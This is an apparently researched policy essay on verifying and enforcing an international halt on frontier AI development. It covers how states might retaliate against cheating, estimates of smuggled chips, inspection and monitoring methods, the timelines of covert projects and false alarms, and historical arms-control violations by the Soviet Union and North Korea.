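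*When should a state attack?* AI improves by small steps, and a state that tolerates one step by a rival may find it hard to explain why it won't tolerate the next. Hendrycks and colleagues want the powers to agree on an escalation ladder so that neither misreads the other's actions. Their example of a ladder sets out the order of the attacks but says much less about what would provoke each one. They single out the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, which they think would probably lead to a loss of control if a state pursued it at full speed. But human involvement in research could decline gradually, and outsiders may not be able to tell when it has ended. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one that has no final solution and needs constant adjustment.

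The MIRI draft's cap on training is arbitrary, but it sets the same limit for both sides, so a government that exceeds it can't easily claim that it misunderstood.

The attacker also has to know how close the project is to finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage against most AI companies is easy, and suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a site and report only whether it was keeping the rules. Algorithmic progress would be much harder to track than construction. In early research cited by MIRI's team, about two-thirds of recent AI innovations used less computing power than 16 H100s would supply. A rival that monitored only buildings and power lines could miss most of those innovations and might attack too early or too late.

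Another drawback of covert sabotage is that the victim may never realise anybody interfered, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames its own engineers will repair the system and try again, and other governments will not learn that cheating was punished. A government could also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

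A project that was spread over many small sites, or that kept copies of its models elsewhere, would be harder to disable than one enormous data centre. The MAIM proposal depends on frontier AI needing a great deal of hardware in a few places, which was broadly true in 2025. If projects become smaller, it proposes better inspection, along with threats against other things that the state values. Inspection would face the same difficulties as verifying a halt. Threats against a state's other assets could hurt it more, but they turn an attack on a computer project into a much wider conflict.

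To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and improving cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles. They also propose that the powers agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. These measures would reduce the number of deaths in an attack. It is less clear that they would reduce the chance of war, since a government that had just lost its most important industrial project might retaliate even if the site was remote. Hendrycks and colleagues think an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in "extreme escalation". That prospect may deter a government from starting one, but it should also make its rivals nervous about carrying out a threat to attack it.

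### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada are meant to settle the response to cheating before it happens. The AI Futures Project prefers that the owners destroy their own machines, which would make bombing unnecessary. If the deal collapsed and Chinese forces moved towards the Mongolian sites, the Americans would destroy their machines there as they left, and the Chinese would do the same in Canada.

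A data centre's location matters because one further from the rival might survive. The two countries might then fight over it, or one might seize and hold it. Both might instead decide that attacking it was too much trouble, which would leave a huge stock of computing power for the race that followed. Each side would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in storage, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, and would fall back on that reserve.

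That reserve makes the threat easier to carry out, because a government that destroys its main data centres doesn't lose everything, but it makes the punishment milder for the same reason. A violator that can count on returning to the old balance of power faces something like Iklé's restoration, though it also loses whatever it built abroad under the deal. With a smaller reserve, retaliation would hurt the violator more and leave less hardware for a race, but the injured state would be more reluctant to carry it out.

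An American commander about to lose a data centre to Chinese troops has good reason to destroy it, so that part of the plan is believable. It is less clear who would act first. If America cheats and the Chinese army stays at home, nobody in Mongolia has a reason to destroy a data centre. China would have to send troops towards the site, knowing that it would probably lose its own data centres in Canada. As Davidson pointed out, it might prefer to keep them and join the race. The plan would be more credible if an agreed signal automatically triggered the destruction, but then a false alarm could destroy much of the world's computing power.

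One of the plan's authors estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

### When a threat is believed

A government deciding whether to cheat will consider how its rival would want to respond after discovering the violation. Gan asked this about restarting development, and the same question applies to other responses. A rival would be willing to impose sanctions if it could do without the trade, and would fairly readily use covert sabotage because it would give up little by doing so. It would attack a nuclear power only if its leaders were very frightened of the AI project and reasonably sure they could stop it.

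Governments can make some threats more credible by preparing to carry them out. Koch and colleagues advise the United States to work out, before it signs an agreement, which violations are likely and how it would respond to each. They admit that a government may not want others to know that it is planning for its partner to cheat. But the plan can't deter a potential violator who doesn't know about it, and publishing it would show that the government has largely decided how to respond.

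A government that relies on allies to carry out a threat needs evidence they will accept. America couldn't cut off a violator's chip supply for long without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales. Their governments would ask for proof, but the best proof might be hard to share because it came from an agent inside the project or a satellite whose abilities are secret. Roberts points out that countries not threatened by a violation have often shown little interest in punishing it. A secret bid for superintelligence ought to threaten everybody, but only governments that believe superintelligence is possible will see it that way. A government can sabotage the project or restart its own development without allied approval, which is one reason it might choose these options even when sanctions would be safer.

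The threat of attack gives a state no reason to comply if it expects its rivals to attack its data centres whatever it does. Even a smaller risk of mistaken attack weakens the incentive. Suppose compliance is worth 6 to a state, a secret lead is worth 10, and being attacked leaves it with 2. The chance of detection must then exceed 50 per cent for compliance to be the better choice. If the state also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its rival will mistake its ordinary AI services for a forbidden project and attack, compliance is worth only 5 on average, and the threshold rises to 63 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that rivals can leave alone data centres that only run services for customers.

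### Rushing and hiding

The threat of retaliation can also change how a state cheats. MIRI's team worries that a government may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before anybody stops it. Other governments that noticed would probably try sabotage. But if they had their own chips and weren't sure sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

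Suppose a covert project has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month. If it takes 12 months, it has a 54 per cent chance of finishing undetected. Skipping the safety work shortens it to eight months and raises that chance to 66 per cent. If a secret lead is worth 30, rushing is worth about 3.4 to the violator under the mild punishment from the earlier example (P = 2) and about 4.9 under the harsh one (P = −10). The harsh punishment makes cheating less attractive overall, but in this example the lead is valuable enough that the state cheats under either punishment, and the harsh one gives it more reason to skip the safety work.

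The same pressure encourages states to hide their work. A state that fears an attack on its large data centres might split its work among smaller ones, or rely more on research that needs few chips. It could also stop telling its own officials what it was doing, which would make the project harder to find and probably harder to control. Its rival, now able to see less, might attack while it still knew where the targets were.

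If a government expects the same punishment whether it shuts down its covert project or continues, it has little reason to stop once it thinks its rivals are close to finding it. The MIRI draft gives an accused state five days to explain itself, which also gives it time to back down. But if a violator could win the contest in two weeks, those five days would use up more than a third of the time left to respond.

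## Technical estimates of whether a secret AI project would be found

The examples so far have assumed a chance of discovery. To estimate the real chance, an analyst has to know how many chips would escape control, how likely anyone would be to find a project that used them, and how long finding it would take. If few chips escape, a covert project will be slow, which leaves years to search for it, but also small and so harder to find.

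### How many chips would go missing

The best evidence on missing chips comes from smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but traders have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) used a probabilistic model built on public reporting to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Online sellers' listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered those data patchy and probably unreliable.

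In April 2026, Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged cases of chip smuggling up to the end of 2025. Using a model, it estimated the true total at 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, journalists and prosecutors have noticed less than half of the smuggled computing power.

That is about the best measure of a detection rate anyone has produced, but it isn't a very good one. The total comes from a model, most of the allegations haven't been proved in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The smugglers were also evading export rules, not treaty inspectors, and intelligence agencies may know of undisclosed cases. On the other hand, someone who knows that a shipment entered China may still not know where the chips are now.

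A halt would have the same problem. The seller's records may list a smuggled chip as belonging to a company in a third country. If Beijing left that chip off the register, American inspectors comparing China's declaration with sales to China would find nothing missing.

Only forecasts exist for a halt itself. An author at the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects inspectors to locate the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. Asked how many chips inspectors would miss, he answers "Nobody knows" and then guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement began, and others might pool hardware that wasn't made for AI, although he thinks pooling would be easy to detect.

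The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* gives a more elaborate estimate. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' execution of the plan's policies are competent. China could then hold between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the Americans "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is about 0.5 per cent, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An American project could probably divert a similar share, but that estimate is based on less study.

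| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: alleged smuggling to end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 | Count of public allegations |
| Epoch AI: all smuggling to end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Model |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team: chips hidden under a halt | 10,000 to 500,000 | One author's guess |
| AI Futures Project: competent Chinese diversion | 1.5 million | Model with judged inputs |
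| Covert project in the Plan A scenario | 500,000 | Assumption for a story |

The last two figures are for a world with far more chips than today's. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so its covert project holds 0.25 per cent of them. The median estimate of 1.5 million implies a total of about 300 million, presumably because the stock keeps growing until the deal starts.

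Even at the low end of the MIRI guess, 10,000 H100s running at half speed would reach the MIRI draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Chip controls alone therefore couldn't stop a determined government from breaching the cap, but they might keep a covert project from going far beyond it.

### What monitoring can reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that declared data centres do only what their owners report and checking that nobody runs a large undeclared one. The study draws on 18 expert interviews. RAND, an American research organisation, released it as a working paper in July 2025 without formal peer review.

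Records of chip production help mainly in detecting undeclared sites. Most AI chips come from a manufacturing process that only two or three factories are likely to support, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could install cameras at the factories, count components at each stage and confirm that defective parts are destroyed. They could then subtract the declared chips from the number produced to find how many were unaccounted for.

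The subtraction is inexact because chips fail. The MIRI Technical Governance Team sees this as helpful, since a hidden stock should shrink over the years, but knows of no good estimate of how fast chips burn out. Until someone measures that rate, a government can also blame breakage for chips missing from its register. Production records also can't account for chips made years before counting began, or for those made in Chinese factories unless China admits inspectors.

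Satellites and power data are useful for finding large sites. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would draw 350 megawatts before cooling, a sizable share of a large power station's output. Ten thousand would draw 7 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary factories use. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project with the same computing power is harder to spot.

A state can gather this kind of evidence without its rival's consent, but the evidence gives limited detail. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues that also appeared in July 2025, concludes that unilateral methods can show in broad terms how another country is investing in chips and electricity, but can't reliably show what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger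 methods.

On-site inspections can establish what a suspicious building contains, but inspectors depend on leads from other methods to pick the right building.

Inspectors have much better odds at a declared data centre because they can use random sampling. If the owner logs all its work in small pieces, inspectors can rerun a random selection on a computer that both sides trust. If one piece in a hundred is disguised forbidden work, 300 reruns have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one forbidden piece. If only one in a thousand is forbidden, inspectors need about 3,000 reruns for the same chance. These numbers are about the same whether the log holds a hundred thousand pieces or a billion.

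This works only if a rerun would expose the disguise and the log is complete, and neither is assured. The same AI program can give slightly different answers when run twice, and a cheat might design code or data to pass the check. Baker and colleagues would test whether the log is complete by comparing the reported work with the total implied by measurements such as power use, but they say this method still has unsolved technical problems.

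The total has to be very accurate. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the work on 200 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1 per cent would be the output of 2 million, four times the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario. To rule out a project of 500,000, they would have to account for 99.75 per cent. If the stock then grew a hundredfold, as it does under Plan A, they would have to account for 99.9975 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox report an encouraging estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, but the remaining 1 per cent is still a large amount of computing power.

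Human sources are the oldest means of detection and perhaps the best suited to finding an undeclared site. A covert project needs engineers, builders, electricians and officials, any of whom might talk. Suppose each participant has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the project in a given year. With 1,000 participants, the chance that somebody does so within a year is 63 per cent. With 200 it is 18 per cent, and with 50 it is 5 per cent. The one in a thousand figure is made up, and the real one could be lower because a government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower schemes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay.

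They have similar doubts about interviews, which work only if the people questioned can't lie successfully. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up work on reliable lie detectors, ideally in the open so that no single government controls them. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such technology.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three involve hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They consider the layers largely independent and believe each could be enough on its own to verify compliance, if fully developed.

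The result depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If they do, and each has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would expose it 88 per cent of the time. But states will probably still be able to circumvent the hardware layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, and under the same hypothetical assumptions they would expose the violation 66 per cent of the time.

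In practice, the layers of detection would also tend to fail together. A small, loyal team is hard to penetrate by any method that relies on people. A chip that disappeared before the agreement began would have no sensor attached and no new security features, so the hardware layers would help little in finding it. They would be more useful against a government that misused chips it had declared.

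Harack and colleagues also judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. They propose fitting data centres with simple, purpose-built verification hardware and building a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to analyse the results without revealing secrets. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's version would cost a few billion dollars for the initial hardware and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

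Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A verification scheme that works under such pessimistic assumptions should be fairly robust. But a conclusion that a rule is verifiable is still a judgement about what engineers could build, and it doesn't give the probability of catching somebody who breaks the rule.

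The Baker study is narrower. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months and deliberately excludes smaller ones, to avoid intruding on ordinary research. The two studies agree on much, but they are not entirely independent. Miles Brundage worked on both, and Aaron Scher, who led the MIRI draft, is also an author of the Oxford report. The field is small, and most of the people estimating whether verification can work are also trying to make it work.

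### How long a covert project would take

The case for Plan A depends more on hidden chips being too few to matter quickly than on finding every one. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in the computing power used for research would make an explosive burst of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

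In the scenario, about half of the world's AI chips, which total 300 million H100-equivalents, are used for research and development. A covert project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would therefore have about a hundredth of the open projects' research computing power. If each tenfold cut in computing power makes progress six times slower, a burst of progress that would take the open projects a year would take the covert one 36 years. The table also includes an assumed 5 per cent chance of discovery each year.

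| Slowdown for each tenfold cut | Time to finish | Chance of discovery before finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 12 years | 46% |
| 6 times | 36 years | 84% |
| 8 times | 64 years | 96% |

The years in the table are only illustrative. The table shows that uncertainty about the speed of research can matter as much as uncertainty about the inspectors. With the same monitoring, discovery in time is either about as likely as not or close to certain, depending on how fast the research moves.

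A covert project would also benefit from outside research. Plan A calls for publishing training research, and one of its authors estimates that a covert project could use about 38 per cent of all the progress made under the deal. That share would fall to 24 per cent if selected auditors and researchers worked in isolation and released only agreed safety findings, and to 7 per cent under the strictest secrecy. But secrecy would also reduce how much of the information needed for safety decisions reaches the wider world, from 90 per cent under full publication to about 40 per cent under the middle arrangement and none under the strictest. These are also rough personal estimates.

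A commenter on the AI Futures Project's research list objected that 1.5 million H100s is an enormous amount of hardware in absolute terms. He estimated that a human brain performs about a million billion operations a second, and that the hidden chips could perform at least 1.5 million times as many. If somebody discovered an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the covert project could run the equivalent of more than a million human brains. The author replied that this was why Plan A lets hardware grow while holding back algorithms, since algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. He added that the 1.5 million figure did not yet account for the chance of detection.

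The reply is fair, but it makes the plan's safety depend on nobody finding a much better algorithm. That includes the covert project, which wouldn't be following the rules against looking for one.

One of the plan's authors estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that, in the first ten years, a covert project wins despite the deal or gets far enough to force the other parties to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the scenario, which gives a covert Chinese project less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough to win. The 20 per cent estimate is broader, since it covers projects by either country and includes those only on course to win. But it should also account for the chance that nobody tries, which the same author thinks quite likely. If there were an even chance of an attempt, a 20 per cent overall risk would mean that an attempt had a 40 per cent chance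 of getting that far.

The difference may just reflect disagreement within the AI Futures Project, which acknowledges that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Each estimate is a judgement that combines hidden chips, detection and speed into one number, so none of them is the chance that inspectors would succeed.

### Faster cheating at declared sites

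A government that seized its own declared data centres wouldn't need decades, so the question is whether other states would notice within days. Open seizure should be easy to notice because inspectors would lose access. Plan A would also add a technical barrier. Forethought explains that American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. If a country expelled the inspectors, its chips would shut down unless it had already found a way to bypass the lock.

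Forbidden research is harder to detect when it runs on some of the chips in a data centre that appears to be serving customers. Detecting it there depends on the sampling and accounting methods that Baker and colleagues consider immature. Davidson lists quick and reliable detection as the first challenge facing the plan's threat to destroy data centres.

### Why research is harder to monitor than chips

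Research on better algorithms is harder to track than chips, which are physical objects from known factories, because an idea can be worked out on paper and carried across a border in somebody's head. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that it has no precise definition of the research its draft would restrict and no settled method for verifying that researchers have stopped. It is still cautiously optimistic, mainly because few people have worked on the problem.

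Limiting chips would slow research somewhat, because researchers usually have to train models to test their ideas. But the early study that found two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s also found that about two-thirds used less than 10²² FLOP in their experiments. The draft requires no approval for experiments that small, so by that count its chip controls would hold back only around a third of algorithmic innovation.

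A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A was much less worried, claiming without a source that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both figures might be roughly right, since one counts innovations and the other seems to be weighted by how much each contributes. A researcher might use a handful of chips to discover a technique that becomes valuable only in a very large model. The AI Futures Project hopes to encourage this kind of progress because it would benefit the legal projects and be of little use to a small covert one.

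Inspectors could also make it harder to test new ideas at scale. The MIRI team proposes that they check the code for any training run above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips, probably automatically, against a list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. A covert project could then use monitored chips only for small experiments and would have to run larger ones on its hidden chips.

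The other approach is to watch the researchers. The leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical, and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. The MIRI author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present speed. Keeping track of 500 people looks feasible. The team would also place auditors inside AI companies, a measure with a precedent in American nuclear power plants, which each have two government inspectors on site.

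He describes these as gut estimates, and they could be significantly wrong because other researchers might replace the 500 within a few years, particularly if a government trained them for the purpose. The approach also assumes that people do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, knowing where the experts are will be much less reassuring, which is one of the team's main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

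Better algorithms shrink the project that inspectors have to find. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips when the halt begins. The table below shows how many chips the same work would need in later years if algorithms keep cutting the required computation by a factor of three each year. The right-hand column assumes that restrictions on research slow progress to a third of that pace.

| Years into the halt | Chips needed at the full pace | Chips needed at a third of the pace |
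|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 48,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 23,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 11,000 |
| 8 | 15 | 5,300 |

At the full pace, the project would take about four years to drop out of the range that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor, and after eight years it would need fewer chips than the MIRI draft requires anyone to register. At a third of the pace, reaching that registration threshold would take 24 years. The calculation is crude because researchers achieved the threefold yearly gain while sharing ideas and using ever more chips, and progress might slow under a halt whatever the rules said. Still, it suggests that a long halt depends at least as much on slowing research as on counting hardware. Even if a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, algorithms improving at the full pace would make the remaining chips together 2.7 times as useful as the whole stock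 had been a year earlier.

After several years, the inspectors might not know what size of project to look for. The MIRI team discusses an odd remedy, in which the international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a covert one might have, to find out how far it could get. This would resemble the way companies hire people to attack their own computer systems, but it would also deliberately advance the technology that the halt was supposed to stop, perhaps to keep up with a covert project that didn't exist.

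### False alarms

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose an intelligence agency would flag 90 per cent of covert projects in a given year, but would also wrongly flag a compliant rival in 5 per cent of years. If a government initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the rival was cheating, an alarm should raise its estimate to 67 per cent. If its initial estimate was 2 per cent, an alarm should raise it only to 27 per cent, so the accusation would probably be false. Over ten years, a state that never cheated would have a 40 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm.

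The problem is worse when analysts search a whole country. If they examine 2,000 industrial sites that use enough power to run a covert project, and wrongly suspect 1 per cent of them, they will have 20 false leads. Checking them all would use up the challenge inspections that the MIRI draft allows in one country each year. Inspections could clear up these suspicions, but they could also expose other secrets, which is the risk Coe and Vaynman describe.

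Governments can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but they will then miss more real projects or find them later. The Plan A estimate of diverted chips already assumes a high standard of proof, because it counts every chip China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The United States might well have suspicions about many of those chips. If it were willing to act on suspicion, fewer chips would count as hidden, but it would falsely accuse China more often.

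## Case histories of arms control violations

Governments have had to act on uncertain evidence of cheating before. The Soviet Union, North Korea and Russia each secretly broke an arms control agreement, the Soviet Union at least twice. Iran kept to a nuclear deal until after the United States left it, then openly broke the limits. None of these governments has published a full record of its reasoning, so most claims about their motives are inferences by defectors, historians or rival intelligence agencies.

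### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme. It grew to 40 or 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could together start producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

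Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the decision mainly from interviews with scientists, because the official papers are still secret. He thinks the generals wanted weapons that no rival knew about or could defend against. In their view, genetically engineered diseases might kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or offset China's advantage in numbers. The scientists had a different motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, apparently realised that he could get money for genetic engineering by presenting it as a source of weapons. A foreign government estimating what Moscow would gain from cheating could easily have overlooked this motive.

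The military value of the programme is disputed. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems couldn't reach the American mainland and saw no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. But Ken Alibek says in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) that officers asked him in 1988 how quickly he could supply anthrax for such missiles. Alibek was second in command of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency that ran much of the programme.

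Zilinskas lists a "high probability" of keeping the programme secret among the six factors behind the decision. This is his inference, but a reasonable one, since no inspectors could visit and the drug industry provided cover. But secrecy also meant the Soviet Union couldn't use the weapons to deter anybody, because it denied having them.

### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, and reporters watched the army destroy its stocks. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed former weapons scientists, and the KGB had claimed in briefings to all of them that the American work was continuing.

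The United States had encouraged this belief. After Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow that a covert programme was still running. Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He adds that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, though papers written at least 15 years later are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

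*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a narrower effect, citing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history. Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were making one. Both conclusions could be right, since a government might decide to cheat for one reason and how much to produce for another.

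In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American weapons sites. At one site, the visitors insisted on seeing a suspicious building and found a heap of grey powder, which a colonel tasted and identified as road salt. At another, an officer climbed a water tower to confirm what it was. Alibek came home convinced that the Americans had stopped their weapons work. His superior and another official attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming the visit proved the opposite, and the army recommended that offensive research continue.

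Alibek later decided that the most senior Soviet officials must have known there was no American programme, because their spies never found real evidence of one. Zilinskas also thinks the intelligence chiefs would have known. The false belief was therefore probably sincere among laboratory staff and less so among senior officials. Inspection is supposed to reassure each side that the other is complying, but here any reassuring findings had to pass through officials whose own programme depended on the belief that the Americans were cheating.

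### Caught by a defector

In 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government didn't believe them and, according to the National Security Archive, made the outbreak a major part of its case against Moscow in the 1980s. But it couldn't prove what had happened. Much better evidence came in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

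The United States and Britain responded quietly. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, notes that President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, five weeks after the defection and didn't raise the subject. They had Germany's future to discuss, and Gorbachev was losing power at home. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May 1990.

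Soviet officials decided to keep lying. The defence minister had already objected to exchanging information with the Americans because it would contradict everything Moscow had said. When Alibek delivered a draft reply to the protest, the deputy foreign minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). In August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons", using prepared talking points reproduced in the Meselson Archive's *Biological weapons*.

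Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed Moscow to close its biological weapons programme, without success. He says Politburo papers prove that Gorbachev knew about it. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear and points out that officials misled Gorbachev as well as foreigners.

The programme shrank only as the Soviet Union collapsed. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed, and Russia agreed to open its laboratories, as the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992) reported. American and European aid helped convert the civilian sites to legitimate work and gave outsiders access to them. But Russian negotiators stalled over the military sites until talks ended in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners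 when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A radar ten storeys high is hard to hide, unlike a germ laboratory. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a radar in the interior might help run a national missile defence. In mid-1983, according to Asia Times, American satellites discovered an early-warning radar deep in Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk. American analysts concluded that it had already been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

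The Soviet Union seems to have broken the treaty mainly to save money. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet officials, Savel'yev and Detinov. A lawful site in the far north would have had terrible weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister and the General Staff instead chose Krasnoyarsk, where they could say the radar was for tracking objects in space. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that nobody had imagined such serious political complications.

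Soviet planners must have expected the Americans to see the radar. They apparently misjudged the American response, as Koch and colleagues also concluded. American hardliners took the radar as evidence that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war, a much more alarming motive than avoiding the cost of building in the Arctic.

In December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, admitted in an internal note held by the National Security Archive that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the ABM Treaty. In public, the Soviet government continued to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Another Soviet paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, recorded that the Americans would accept only dismantling, and responded with a complaint about an American radar in Greenland.

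The Soviet government let Americans tour the radar site in 1987 and halted construction that October. In July 1988, national security adviser Powell told President Reagan in a memorandum that the president's advisers were split over whether to declare a "material breach" (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*). Later that month, the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar, apparently because it feared such a declaration (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*).

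Shevardnadze gave way in September 1989 and admitted to the Soviet parliament a month later that the radar was an "open violation". The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that he implied the armed forces had misled the civilian leadership. That may be partly true, but Katayev's note shows that at least one party official had known for almost three years.

This is the clearest success of the five cases. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar was an obstacle to it. His government also hoped to preserve the ABM Treaty to slow American research on defences in space. So Washington could withhold something that Moscow valued more than the radar. Washington also had plenty of time, because the radar was useless until it was finished. The Soviets conceded six years after the discovery.

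### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't allow regular inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) until 1992. That May, it declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. If it had secretly separated more, it could keep the extra plutonium for a bomb while appearing to comply. American analysts later estimated that it might have hidden enough for one or two bombs.

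A former inspector recalled in an oral history for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that North Korea's "chemical laboratory" was bigger than a standard plant for separating plutonium. The inspectors were uneasy and took many samples. Inspectors can date traces of plutonium because one form, plutonium-241, decays into americium, with half of it decaying in about 14 years. The more americium they find, the longer ago the plutonium was purified. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium North Korea had declared also did not match its nuclear waste, which the IAEA took as a sign of undeclared plutonium.

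The common explanation is that North Korea underestimated what inspectors could learn from samples. Its officials sounded confident. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in May 1992 the foreign minister told visiting Americans that the International Atomic Energy Agency could see anything it liked, even facilities missing from the official list. Until shortly before then, the agency had mainly checked records and measured declared material, so North Korea may not have expected a forensic investigation.

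But North Korea did anticipate some forms of detection. According to the United Nations, the United States gave the agency satellite pictures of two undeclared structures of a kind used to store nuclear waste, which had been camouflaged with planted trees and other materials. The government presumably knew that the waste could incriminate it, but perhaps didn't realise that specks of material inside the plant could too.

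That reading fits the evidence but is still an inference. The foreign minister could have been bluffing, or nobody may have told him what the engineers had done. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal official, told NK News that North Korea probably still has "residual angst" about being caught. Surprise at the findings would explain that angst, but a government could also resent being caught at something it knew was risky.

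According to an IAEA report, the agency explained its concerns in detail to North Korea's atomic energy minister in a meeting that ended on 1 December 1992, and expected answers by January. North Korea refused access to the two suspected waste sites, calling them military. The agency demanded a special inspection, and its board endorsed the demand in February 1993. The next month, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

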